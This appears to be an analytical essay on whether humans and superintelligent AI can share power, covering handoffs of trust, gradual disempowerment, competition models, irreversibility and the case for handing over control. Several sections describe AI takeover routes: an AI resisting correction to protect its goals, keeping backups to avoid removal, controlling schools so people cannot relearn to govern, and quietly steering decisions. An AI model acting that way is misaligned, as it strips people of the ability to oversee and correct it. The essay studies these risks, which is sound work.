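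In the small decision handoff, Kokotajlo stopped choosing how his code was organised. He gave the AI a general goal and accepted its suggestions unless he could see within two seconds that they were absurd. The large example comes from the scenario's slowdown ending, where a superintelligence called Safer-4 obeys a human committee. Safer-4 negotiates a complicated treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee raises no objection. Whenever members objected before, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they eventually agreed.

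People can make either handoff without the other, which gives four combinations:

| | People make the important decisions | AIs make the important decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People could stop the AIs | Most governments today | A ministry that adopts whatever its AI recommends but could replace the AI |
| AIs could take over | A watchman that leaves politics to people | Safer-4 and its committee |

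If power were one quantity, we could say whether humans have more of it in the ministry or under the watchman. Citizens under the watchman choose their own laws, but only while the AI lets them. Officials in the ministry choose very little, though they could start choosing again. Which group has more power depends on whether one cares more about making decisions now or about being able to resume making them.

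Kokotajlo compares the problem with hiring a chief executive for a charity. One candidate might lie to the board and push out her critics until nobody could dismiss her. Another would obey every instruction, but because her values differ from the board's, she would gradually take the charity in a direction the board does not want. He expects powerful people to trust AIs too early and hand over decisions too late. AIs might then control their own data centres and be able to take over, while people still slowed everything else down by insisting on approving it. He thinks this could combine the worst of both mistakes, even though it would look like a compromise if power were measured on a single scale.

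### Whether there is a moment of transfer

A critic replied that both ideas are imprecise because they are matters of degree, and that the word "handoff" makes a gradual change sound like a single event. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says its shareholders have handed over trust. The critic also worried that someone could start from the weak claim that AIs running an economy could take over if they all acted together, and then conclude that people will inevitably make a much riskier transfer. The critic would rather ask how much oversight people have, how well the checks work, and whether one AI holds power or many different ones do.

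Kokotajlo liked the comparison with employees, said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms, and asked for better ones. He did not accept that the ideas were untestable, though he agreed that it would help if they were easier to measure. He also had a practical reason for keeping them apart, which was that people who plan to rely on very capable AIs often say humans will remain in charge because they will approve every decision, but humans can still hand over trust under such a plan.

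The critic's point about one AI or many suggests a way to express how much people trust AI. Suppose AIs run 60% of a country's power grids, networks and weapons, and nobody could dislodge a group that controlled more than 30%. If the AIs are all copies of one model, a single flaw in its values could be enough to cause a takeover. If five developers supply 12% each, at least three separately trained models would have to act together to take over. People have automated the same amount in both cases, but the second requires less trust if the models' flaws are independent.

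Control over decisions also comes in degrees. Another reader described a president who makes every decision himself but bases them all on briefings from Agent-4. In *Power: A Radical View*, the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguishes among winning a decision, controlling which questions come up for decision, and shaping what people want. The president still wins every decision, but Agent-4 controls the agenda and may influence what he wants.

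### Formal authority and real influence

Kulveit and colleagues treat the economy, culture and the state separately, and they distinguish two ways people influence each. Explicit control is deliberate steering, such as voting, and implicit control comes from being needed.

A group can have explicit control without implicit control, or the reverse. Foreign workers make up most of Qatar's labour force but cannot vote there. Retired people in democracies can vote, although few employers need them. They have kept their pensions and much of their political influence, which is some evidence that explicit control can outlast implicit control. But workers have their own reason to protect pensioners, because they expect to grow old, and AIs would have no such reason to protect people.

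Explicit control can also become a formality. British monarchs can in theory refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how voters might end up in the same position. Governments that use AI to allocate resources come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they bypass it. Each time they do, officials lose some of the skill they would need to challenge the AI, which makes bypassing deliberation again look more sensible. Elections continue and representatives still approve budgets, but the AI systems that write the recommendations make the real choices.

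Sahoo models this with an equation for human capacity, meaning the ability of institutions to contest and change what AI recommends. Capacity shrinks each year by 8% times the fraction of decisions people delegate, and by a further 9% if it goes unused. If people delegate half of all decisions but keep their skills in use, capacity halves in about 17 years. If they delegate everything and stop practising, it halves in under four years.

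Sahoo also claims that the model has a good outcome, in which people start with enough capacity to limit delegation. But capacity can never rise in the model's equation, which leaves out real governments' ability to train and recruit people. A society that kept delegating even a small, fixed fraction of its decisions would eventually lose nearly all its capacity, so the good outcome requires delegation to fall to zero. The model therefore illustrates how people can keep authority after losing influence, but it assumes much of the decline it is meant to explain.

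A group's share of power is also different from its level of power, which is how much the group can do. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America today. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, yet their cultures have little influence within the states around them. Someone who mainly wants to live as they choose might accept humans having a tiny share of power if their level of power stayed high, but someone who wants humanity to direct its own future could not.

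### A model with two quantities

Ecologists have a simple model for two groups that compete. Like the model of Lo and Zhao, it follows the two sides separately, so it can represent levels as well as shares. Let H be human power and A be AI power, each measured so that a side would reach 1 if it were alone:

dH/dt = H(1 − H − αA)

dA/dt = A(1 − A − βH)

Each side grows until something holds it back. Human power limits its own growth through the term −H, because people compete with one another for land, money and office. The number α is the strength with which a unit of AI power holds people back, compared with a unit of human power. The number β is the strength with which a unit of human power holds AI back. Where both sides can persist at constant levels, those levels are

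H = (1 − α)/(1 − αβ) and A = (1 − β)/(1 − αβ)

| α | β | Balance point | What happens from a mixed start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 each | Both sides settle at the balance |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 each | Knife-edge: the side that starts larger displaces the other |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | None | AI rises to 1 and humans fall to 0 |

*Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) gives the general rule. Both sides last if α and β are both below 1, one displaces the other if both are above 1, and the side with the advantage always wins if only one is above 1. Near the unstable balance in the middle row, a small gap between the sides doubles about every 3.5 units of time. One unit is the time a small, unopposed side takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

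The values of α and β depend on how much the two sides compete for the same things. *Individual-based model for coevolving competing populations* explains in biological terms that two species coexist when competition within each species is stronger than competition between them. α is high if AIs and people want the same land, electricity and public offices, and low if AIs mostly want computing power while people mostly want homes and a say in local government. Competition can also be lopsided, as in the bottom row, where AI takes a great deal from people and they take little from it.

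This explains where the sign in the one-variable model of the human share could come from. If x is the human share, H/(H + A), the two equations combine into

dx/dt = (H + A) · x(1 − x) · [(1 − α) − (2 − α − β)x]

With α and β both at 0.5, the last factor is 0.5 − x, so the share returns to one half. With both at 1.5, it is x − 0.5, so any departure from one half grows. In this model, anyone who argues that shared power must tip to one side is arguing that AI and people will compete too closely, or that AI will have the advantage.

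The human share of power doesn't show how much power people have. When α and β are both 0.5, people have half of all power but a third less than they would have without AI. If each side helped the other, with α and β at −0.5, both would settle at 2. The human share would still be half, but people would have three times as much power as when α and β are 0.5.

The equations above also assume that AI alone would reach only the same level as people alone, which is implausible for a superintelligence. Replacing the 1 in AI's equation with K makes K the level AI would reach alone. Human power then settles at (1 − αK)/(1 − αβ) if that is positive.

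| AI's level on its own, K | α and β | Human power | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1% |

People keep some power only if αK is below 1. Every time K doubles, the largest overlap α that leaves people any power halves. Laws that reserved land, electricity or public office for people would lower α, but they would have to keep lowering it as AI grew. Separate kinds of power are therefore not enough by themselves to keep power shared. In the bottom row, people keep half of what they would have had alone, but almost all of the world's power belongs to AI.

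These equations model crowding out but not attack. With α and β at 0.5, humans recover from any loss that leaves H above zero, even one that cuts it to 0.01. An AI that had seized power by force could prevent that recovery. *A New Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition With Strategic Aggression* (2020) adds open hostility to the equations because the classic version covers only competition for resources.

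### Whether one kind of power can buy the others

Having separate kinds of power does not help people much if whoever holds one kind can use it to gain the others. The English Church and the Crown shared power for centuries, and the Church owned a great deal of land. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed some 800 religious houses and took their property. Until then, an observer might have concluded that wealth and political authority were independent.

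People's loss of influence over one institution can also spread to others without anyone seizing power. Suppose people have lost some influence over the economy, culture and the state. They would regain half of the lost influence over each per year if the other two had no effect. But a loss in one also adds 30% of its size per year to the loss in each of the others. The numbers are invented, and the rates apply continuously.

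| Institutions linked | Yearly change in a loss they share equally |
|---|---|
| One | Shrinks by 50% |
| Two | Shrinks by 20% |
| Three | Grows by 10% |

Any two of these institutions would recover from a shared loss, but all three together would not. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' emphasis on links between institutions, because each institution would look healthy if studied alone. It also suggests weakening those links as a remedy. If the spillover fell from 30% to 20%, a loss shared by all three would shrink by 10% a year. Sahoo proposes barriers to spillover, such as restrictions on corporate political spending and independence for cultural institutions.

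Whether power is effectively one quantity depends on how easily one kind of power converts into another. Where strong barriers limit conversion, there are several separate contests, and people could win some of them. As the barriers weaken, the contests merge, and treating power as one quantity becomes a fair approximation. A superintelligence would probably be good at finding ways to turn money into votes or votes into force, which is a reason to expect the barriers to weaken unless people deliberately maintain them.

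### Measuring human power

This would be easier to settle if people could measure their own power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with indicators for each institution. For the economy, these include AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AIs, and how much AIs spend unsupervised. For culture, researchers could track how much popular content humans create, and for politics, how complex laws are, as a rough sign of whether people can still follow them.

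Nobody has a good way to add such indicators together. Sienicki and Sienicki describe humanity's condition by three separate components (biological survival, the capacity of civilisation and human agency) and say that these need not share a scale. A large, healthy population could have no influence, while the survivors of a terrible disaster might still control their own future.

Indicators can also be ambiguous. Sahoo proposes counting how often people challenge AI recommendations, and treats a falling rate as a sign of lost capacity. But the rate can also fall because the system has improved. A high rate can mislead too, because challenges give people little power if almost none succeed. A more direct test would be to plant errors among the recommendations and count how many of them people catch. Airports do something similar when they project fake images of weapons onto the screens of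 baggage scanners.

The largest direct study so far covers individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, the potential to badly distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the AI, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

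Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the person did next. They also deliberately left out a person's circumstances, so a prisoner who sees his situation clearly and acts on his values counts as empowered. We can therefore learn little from their figures about who directs society, since a population could score perfectly on every conversation and still have no say in its government.

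Another approach counts what people could achieve. In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues defined "empowerment" as the amount of information that an agent's actions can transmit to its future surroundings, so an agent whose actions make no difference has none. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this does not clearly measure the ability to reach goals. They start instead from C, the chance that a person would reach a given goal, discounted for delay. The chance takes into account how the AI and other people behave, and the person's own limited knowledge. With the setting they consider natural, a person's power is

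log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

with one term for every goal the person might have. Someone who is sure of being able to reach any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power. So does someone with an even chance of reaching any of 32 goals, because squaring the chances favours reliable options.

Heitzig and Potham then combine individuals' power, giving most weight to the weakest people. In a simple version of their formula, total power is −log₂(2^−I₁ + 2^−I₂ + …), where each I is one person's power in bits. Two people with 10 bits each score 9 together. If one has 18 bits and the other has 2, they score only about 2. A society in which a small group ruled everyone else through obedient AI would therefore get a low score, while a plain measure of the human share of power could miss the inequality. The formula is less suitable for comparing societies of different sizes, since adding anyone with finite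 power lowers the total. For example, four people with 10 bits each score 8, which is less than two such people score.

The measure also depends on how the AI actually behaves, so people would score well under an AI that could interfere with them but did not. It detects interference but misses what Pettit calls domination. One remedy would be to calculate people's power twice, once with the AI behaving as it does now and once with it working against them. If a person can reach eight goals in the first case and two in the second, their power falls from 3 bits to 1. The 2-bit difference would measure how much they have entrusted to the AI, even if they never handed it over at any particular moment.

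*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares what a person could have attained without an AI adviser to what they can expect to attain while responding to its advice. For example, someone who could have attained 10 alone and attains 12 with advice has gained 2, but if they have come to rely on the adviser, they might now attain only 6 without it. The paper therefore also studies how much people can secure whatever the adviser tells them. Under its assumptions, this fallback declines as the relationship deepens. The paper measures all of this by what the person wanted at the start and does not cover advice that changes those wants.

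A usable measure of humans' power over society would need to combine several of these features. It would count what people could bring about if they wanted something different, because people can be satisfied but powerless when an AI gives them what they already want. It would report both the level of human power and humans' share of total power, and show how human power is divided among people. It would also estimate how much power people would keep if AIs stopped cooperating.

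Calculating that last figure for a whole society requires a model of how the society would respond to a hostile AI. Perhaps only another advanced AI could build that model, and people would then have to trust its answer. Simpler tests avoid this problem. A government could run a ministry for a week without its AI to see which decisions the staff could still make, much as hospitals test backup generators by cutting the main supply.

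## Whether the end states are irreversible

A ministry that had come to depend on AI might recover by hiring and training people to do the work. A whole society that had lost power to AI might have nobody left to do the training, or might never get the chance. The failure of a power-sharing arrangement would be a setback if people could regain power afterward, but if they could not, a single failure would be permanent, so the arrangement would have to succeed every year.

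### A slow leak

An absorbing state is one that a system never leaves once it has entered it. Suppose that society is always in one of three states, and that these invented numbers give its chances of moving between them in each decade:

| From | To human control | To a mixed arrangement | To AI dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Mixed arrangement | 5% | 90% | 5% |
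| AI dominance | 0% | 0% | 100% |

AI dominance is the only absorbing state in this model, meaning the only one that society can never leave. A society that starts with a mixed arrangement reaches it after 300 years on average, and has about a 4% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years. Periods of human control only delay it, because society always returns to the mixed arrangement eventually, so the chance of avoiding AI dominance forever is zero. This would still be true if the probabilities varied from decade to decade, as long as the chance of moving from the mixed arrangement to AI dominance never fell below some positive level.

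The mixed arrangement in the table could recover from every small push, such as a lost court case or a bad election, and if it was still standing after 500 years, it could be as sound as on its first day. It would still end eventually, because each decade brings a 5% chance of a push too large to recover from. Showing that an arrangement corrects its small errors therefore doesn't show that it will last indefinitely, although it may last a very long time.

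The result depends on AI dominance being completely irreversible. If people had even a 1% chance per decade of winning back a share of power, society would in the long run spend about 77% of its time under AI dominance, 15% in a mixed arrangement and 8% under human control. If AI dominance and human control were both irreversible, a society that started in the middle would be equally likely to end up permanently at either extreme.

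### How fast the risk must fall

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, worked out the odds of lasting for ever for anything that can fail only once, from computer files to civilisations. If the risk per period never changes, those odds are zero. A 5% risk per decade leaves a 0.6% chance of survival after 100 decades. But if the risk shrinks fast enough, the odds are positive. Let p be the chance of surviving the first period, and let the chance of surviving period t be p raised to the power b^(t−1), where b is between 0 and 1. The chance of surviving for ever is then

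p^(1/(1 − b))

With p = 0.95 and b = 0.5, this is 0.95², or about 90%. The total risk over all future time is then the same as the risk over two decades at the starting level.

The table applies this reasoning to the chance of AI dominance, starting from 5% in the first decade.

| How the risk changes | Chance of avoiding AI dominance for 1,000 years | Chance of avoiding it for ever |
|---|---|---|
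| Stays at 5% per decade | 0.6% | 0% |
| 5% divided by the number of the decade (5%, 2.5%, 1.7% and so on) | 77% | 0% |
| Halves every decade until it reaches 0.1%, then stays there | 82% | 0% |
| Halves every 50 years | 68% | 68% |
| Halves every decade | 90% | 90% |

A risk that keeps falling can still add up to certain failure. In the second row, the arrangement has a 55% chance of surviving for a million years but is still certain to fail eventually. Whether shared power can last therefore depends on whether the risk falls fast enough, and nobody has data on how the risk would change once people and superintelligence shared power.

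There is an economic reason to expect the yearly risk of catastrophe to fall. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner who can give up consumption to make technology safer. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α · x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of possible consumption that society enjoys. If α = 1 and β = 2, and technology doubles while consumption stays the same, x and the risk both halve. Richer societies also have more to lose in a catastrophe and value extra consumption less, so they choose more safety. Risk can then rise at first and later fall towards zero.

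That model has one planner who decides for everyone. Competing firms and states each bear the full cost of their own caution but get only part of the benefit, so the risk could stay high even after everyone grew rich. AI might also improve faster than people could buy protection against it.

Eubanks shows that adding backups can also make the risk fall. Suppose a society relies on safeguards that each have a 50% chance of failing in any decade, and it fails only if all of them fail in the same decade. If it starts with one safeguard, adds another every decade and repairs those that break, it has a 29% chance of lasting for ever. But this works only if the safeguards fail independently. If there is any constant chance, however small, of an event that disables them all at once, the chance of lasting for ever falls to zero. A flaw shared by every AI monitor could cause such an event.

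### What would keep AI in power

Extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible end state, though AI dominance need not lead to it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a disaster that destroyed every government would not cause extinction unless some further mechanism killed the survivors. A dominant AI might also leave billions of people alive and comfortable.

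For those people, the important question is whether they could regain power. In their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful human influence over the direction of civilisation, together with the permanent loss of any realistic means of restoring it. Heavy dependence on AI does not meet this definition, and neither does a temporary loss of control. Failure to recover by a certain date does not alone show that people never will.

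If people had a 1% chance per decade of regaining power, they would still have a 37% chance of being powerless after 1,000 years. Someone living then could not tell from the historical record alone whether the loss of power was permanent. Showing that it is permanent therefore requires explaining what would rule out every way of regaining power.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes one such account, the "extinction doctrine". Its supporters hold that people could not regain control of a superintelligence once it pursued goals incompatible with human interests, because it would be too powerful. The AI's tendency to protect its goals, which also helps a well-meaning watchman stay faithful, would make it resist correction. It could also copy itself and keep backups, so its subjects could not wait for it to age or die.

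AI goals might be less fixed than this argument assumes. People seem to store their values in many habits and intuitions, which change with new experiences. If an AI's values work the same way, they may change over centuries without the AI meaning them to. It might then lose interest in ruling, or hand power back for one of Nardo's reasons.

But the AI's values could change without people regaining power. Dynasties replaced one another in China for more than two thousand years without ordinary subjects gaining the right to choose their rulers. AI dominance could similarly be permanent if AIs with different goals succeeded one another and none of them gave people a say. For people to regain power, the AI's values would have to change toward letting them govern, and people would have to be capable of it when that happened.

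### Whether lost competence comes back

People could lose that ability even if no AI wanted them to. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to handle unfamiliar problems as a stock that grows with practice and decays without it. Let z be this capacity, from 0 to 1, and s the amount of independent diagnosis and experiment that people do. With Battu's illustrative numbers,

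dz/dt = 4s · z²(1 − z) − (1 − s) · z

The square in the first term means capacity is harder to rebuild when little remains, because learners need mentors, working routines and some prior knowledge. AI use, a, ranges from 0 to 1 and reduces practice, so s = 0.85 − 0.6a.

Without AI, capacity settles at about 0.95 and recovers from any loss that leaves it above a threshold of about 0.05. When AI use (a) is 0.5, the resting level has fallen to 0.71 and the threshold has risen to 0.29. The two keep moving gradually closer until they meet and disappear at a = 0.583. Above that level of AI use, capacity can settle only at zero.

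Cutting AI use back to zero restores the old resting level, but capacity returns to that level only if it is still above a threshold of 0.05. If people rely on AI completely and then stop, capacity recovers after four units of time but keeps falling after a little more than five. One unit is the time in which capacity would shrink by 63% with no practice. Once capacity is below the threshold, recovery would require a deliberate effort, such as apprenticeships or retraining, to push it back up.

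In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, the loss of human skill is reversible, but only if AI's benefit falls far below the level that triggered the loss. People in the model copy whichever way of working seems more beneficial, and those who use AI gradually lose their unaided skill. As AI's benefit rises, adoption stays low until the benefit reaches about 0.925, where 1 is the benefit of unaided work at full skill. Adoption then jumps to a high level and average skill collapses. If AI's benefit falls again, adoption stays high until the benefit is down to about 0.325, when people return to unaided work and regain their skills. Because of this dependence on history, called hysteresis, restoring the conditions of the year before the collapse would bring no improvement.

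The same model has a more hopeful result when people seldom switch between ways of working. Those who work without AI then remain highly skilled while average skill declines. This makes unaided work a better alternative and weakens the lock-in, but it also divides the population into experts and dependants. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) has a similar split for a single learner, who ends up either skilled and rarely delegating or unskilled and delegating a lot, depending on where they start.

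*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes two mental abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge, that normally support each other. If AI makes reasoning less effective at building knowledge, the stable level of both can disappear once machine capability passes a threshold. Recovery from small setbacks slows as capability nears the threshold, which could serve as a warning. When the distance to the threshold falls to a quarter, recovery is only about half as fast. If AI instead makes reasoning more effective at building knowledge, both abilities can end up higher than without AI. The main analysis does not test whether reducing machine capability after a collapse would restore the stable level.

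By contrast, the loss of human cognitive ability is fully reversible in the equations of *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), although the paper describes a critical threshold. Ability settles at [a(1 − u) + r]/(bu), where u is the degree of reliance on AI, r is the contribution of education, and a and b are the rates of learning and decay. Each value of u gives only one such level. With a and b equal to 1 and no education, raising u from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts ability from 1 to 0.25, and lowering u to 0.5 again restores it to 1.

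These models give different results because they are based on different assumptions about relearning. If people can learn as easily from nothing as from partial skill, lowering reliance on AI restores the skills they have lost. If relearning depends on existing skill, there may be a point past which they cannot recover those skills. The mathematics cannot show which assumption is right.

These models are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to data on how well societies govern themselves. Battu chose the parameters to show the mechanism, Jolakoski and colleagues varied the effects of AI instead of estimating them, and Wu and colleagues state that they have not validated their equations quantitatively.

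Park, Kim and Han (2026) come closest to real data in *The enrichment paradox*. They fitted a related model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. They acknowledge that this cannot show that technology caused the decline in scores. In their simulations, human capability collapses when AI reaches about 85% of human ability. They call this threshold a hypothesis because their data support only the rates at which skills decay.

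Studies of individuals show that skills can fade quickly. Jolakoski and colleagues describe a trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did about 48% better in practice sessions but scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without it. Students whose AI tutor had guardrails did not score significantly lower. Park and colleagues cite a study of experienced endoscopists, whose rate of finding precancerous growths without AI was 21% lower after 12 weeks of working with it. Neither result shows that the skill would fail to return with practice.

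Park and colleagues predict that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their equation allows recovery from almost nothing if people delegate nothing, and the time depends on the learning rate. The school data give a rate of 0.013. If that is a yearly rate, a society would take about 350 years to climb from almost nothing to half of full capability. But the rate describes the slow movement of national averages, which is a poor guide to how fast people can learn. Every generation of children starts without any mathematics and, if taught, learns a good deal of it in ten years.

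People could probably relearn lost skills as long as there were still books, teachers and a society willing to make the effort. An AI that wanted to stay in power could make the loss irreversible by controlling schools and deciding who may practise those skills. The loss would also help the AI stay in control, since people who had forgotten how to run a power grid would be afraid to switch off the system that ran it for them.

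### Keeping people able to govern

Individual choice will probably not preserve human skills. In the model of Park and colleagues, people delegate more whenever AI is better than they are. A population that has kept its skills has no reason to delegate to AI that is less capable than a fully skilled person. Once AI surpasses the best people, delegating always looks sensible, so the skilled state is no longer stable. A superintelligence surpasses them by definition, so something other than individual convenience would have to keep people in practice.

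One proposal is to require it. Park and colleagues simulated a rule that people must do a fixed share of tasks without AI, in a world where AI has 90% of full human capability:

| Share of tasks done without AI | Human capability that remains (1 = full) |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The second and third tenths of practice each add more capability than the one before, and the fourth adds about as much as the third. Occasional AI breakdowns have a similar effect in the simulations, because people must then do the work themselves. Capability was 0.346 when AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when AI never failed. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly recommends that pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight, so that they can cope if the automation fails.

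But in the table, even 40% practice preserves only about half of full capability, and the pull towards delegation would be stronger with a superintelligence. Using the time AI saves to build other skills would also help only up to a point. When Park and colleagues gave people two skills, moving effort from one to the other helped only while AI was good at just one of them, and people lost both skills once AI was good at both.

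Battu suggests changing how people use AI instead of how much. A medical system could ask doctors for their own diagnosis before giving its answer, or offer competing explanations for them to test. If AI adds to practice in this way, more AI use raises human capacity in Battu's model instead of lowering it. This gives up less of AI's benefit than forbidding it one day in five, but it works only if people do not switch to a system that just gives them the answer.

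For governments, Sahoo proposes rules that let only a supermajority change the budgets of institutions that prevent long-term problems, and that require people to deliberate on the most important decisions even when AI would decide better. In Sahoo's simulations, governments pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Milder remedies, such as registers for contesting AI decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years. The simulations cannot show whether any remedy would reverse the decline, because human capacity never rises in the underlying equation.

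A country would work more slowly than its rivals if it alone adopted these measures. Practising a fifth of all tasks by hand would be hard to defend in an election if a neighbouring country had stopped. The slowdown would be much smaller if people kept only the skills needed to run essential services and to judge whether an AI was doing what it promised. A few thousand people who could operate a power grid by hand might be enough, provided they were not all close to retirement.

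Keeping the ability to govern would help people regain power from a dominant AI if it broke down, if rival AIs needed human allies, or if a well-meaning AI offered to return power. It would not help them overthrow a hostile superintelligence that could stop them from using that ability.

### Could people bind their successors?

Full human control ends if anyone builds a superintelligence and gives it real power, or if it takes power itself. Human control is irreversible only if every later generation prevents this. If each 25-year generation has a 98% chance of keeping a worldwide ban, the ban has about a 45% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the ban depends on ten countries all keeping it, and each has an independent 98% chance of doing so per generation, the chance is about 0.03%.

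People could try to make the ban harder to undo. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, from the research group Forethought, lists developments that could fix society's course for a very long time. They include institutions enforced by AI, a worldwide concentration of power, people who live forever, and the ability to make lasting changes to one's own mind. Immortal rulers would not need to persuade successors to keep the ban, and people who could edit their own preferences might make their opposition to superintelligence permanent.

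Most of these tools would depend on very advanced technology, which AI would probably have to help invent. A society that relied on AI to enforce the ban would have a mixed arrangement, or something close to AI dominance, rather than full human control. Less capable AI might enforce the ban under human supervision, but it would have to keep up with everyone trying to evade the ban.

Amadori and colleagues also describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first country to control a superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, which it could use to stop every rival programme by force and keep its position permanently. This would leave some people in control, if they could control the AI, but Amadori and colleagues doubt that even the winner could be sure its own government would stay stable. Officials could stage a coup, or a new leader could decide that a more independent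 AI would serve the country better.

Stopping technological progress would not make human control safe either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if society stays forever at a level of technology with some constant risk, a catastrophe eventually happens. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe. The 2025 version of their paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero.

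The argument about stagnation does not count against banning only superintelligence, because it concerns the danger of living with technologies that already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the danger of developing new technologies separately, and accept that a halt can lower total risk if the main danger comes from development. They also note that slowing only the most dangerous technologies may reduce risk more than changing the speed of everything. People could ban superintelligence and still improve vaccines, treaties and methods for detecting secret AI projects.

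Those methods would have to keep improving for as long as the ban lasted, because better algorithms and cheaper chips would make a secret project easier to run. If detection improved faster than evasion, the risk of a breach could fall quickly enough to give human control a good chance of lasting. The ban would also depend on people continuing to want it, since each generation would have to pay for inspectors and give up whatever a superintelligence might have offered.

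## Whether people would choose to keep their share

A ban on superintelligence can last only as long as people want it, and so can an arrangement in which humans and AI share power. Even if rivalry, trade or a trustworthy guardian protected the human share from every outside threat, people could still give it up, and some writers argue that they should. People might also give it up reluctantly because keeping it would mean giving up too much else, or approve one sensible proposal after another until little of it is left.

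### The case for giving it up

Scott Alexander defended handing over control in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), the essay that described his five forms of handover. He treats the state as a provider of services people need, such as keeping order, judging disputes and containing epidemics. On this view, a government deserves its position only if it does these jobs well. If an AI did them better, citizens would have as little reason to object as patients whose hospital hires a better surgeon.

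Most people would also have little power to lose. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Someone who already lives under officials they have never met might notice little change except better government.

He seems to prefer the most complete form, "God", in which people are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned. In a passage Teslo quotes, he says he would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

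That condition explains why he would go further than the limited forms. A limit on an AI matters only when people and the AI would decide differently. If the AI is wiser than people and entirely on their side, people are wrong in those cases, so the limit hurts them. Limits protect people from a bad AI, but Alexander assumes the AI is good. The only remaining reason to keep limits is that people may value deciding for themselves even when they decide worse. In the inequality for a self-limiting AI, v stood for that value, and someone who sees the state purely as a service provider would set v close to zero.

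In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues for giving AIs most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. The blogger wants AIs whose values change as they reflect on moral questions. This has some merit, since many earlier societies accepted slavery and an AI that fixed their values in place would have preserved it. But people who hand power to an AI whose values change cannot know which values they will end up living under.

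A more practical argument is based on results. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) writes that Amodei and others at Anthropic think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show fewer crashes.

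Comparing safety records works for cars because everybody agrees that crashes are bad, anyone can count them, and the passenger still chooses the destination. Much of politics is argument about the destination, such as whether to spend a billion dollars on cancer drugs or schools. A safety record might show that an AI should run the hospitals, but it can't show that an AI should settle those arguments.

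### Consent

Even people who would be happy under a benevolent AI might disagree about who has the right to install it. In the handover future Teslo describes, people live in comfort but no longer decide where their civilisation is going. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. Alexander's condition is that "we" determine to our own satisfaction that the AI is aligned, but in practice one company's safety team might make that judgement.

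The service-provider view is weakest here. A customer decides what to order and can switch suppliers, while people living under a godlike AI could do neither. Citizens do more than receive services from a state, because together they can change what the state is for. This ability is the human share. A person's one in 60 million chance of deciding an election is a poor measure of it, since voters have removed many governments together, though hardly any voter has done so alone.

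Defenders of handover can reply that few people consented to the governments they have now. David Hume pointed out in 1748 that almost all governments began in conquest or usurpation. This counts against the view that legitimate rule requires an original agreement. But citizens of a democracy can amend a constitution they never agreed to, whereas a handover to an AI that nobody could remove would bind people not yet born.

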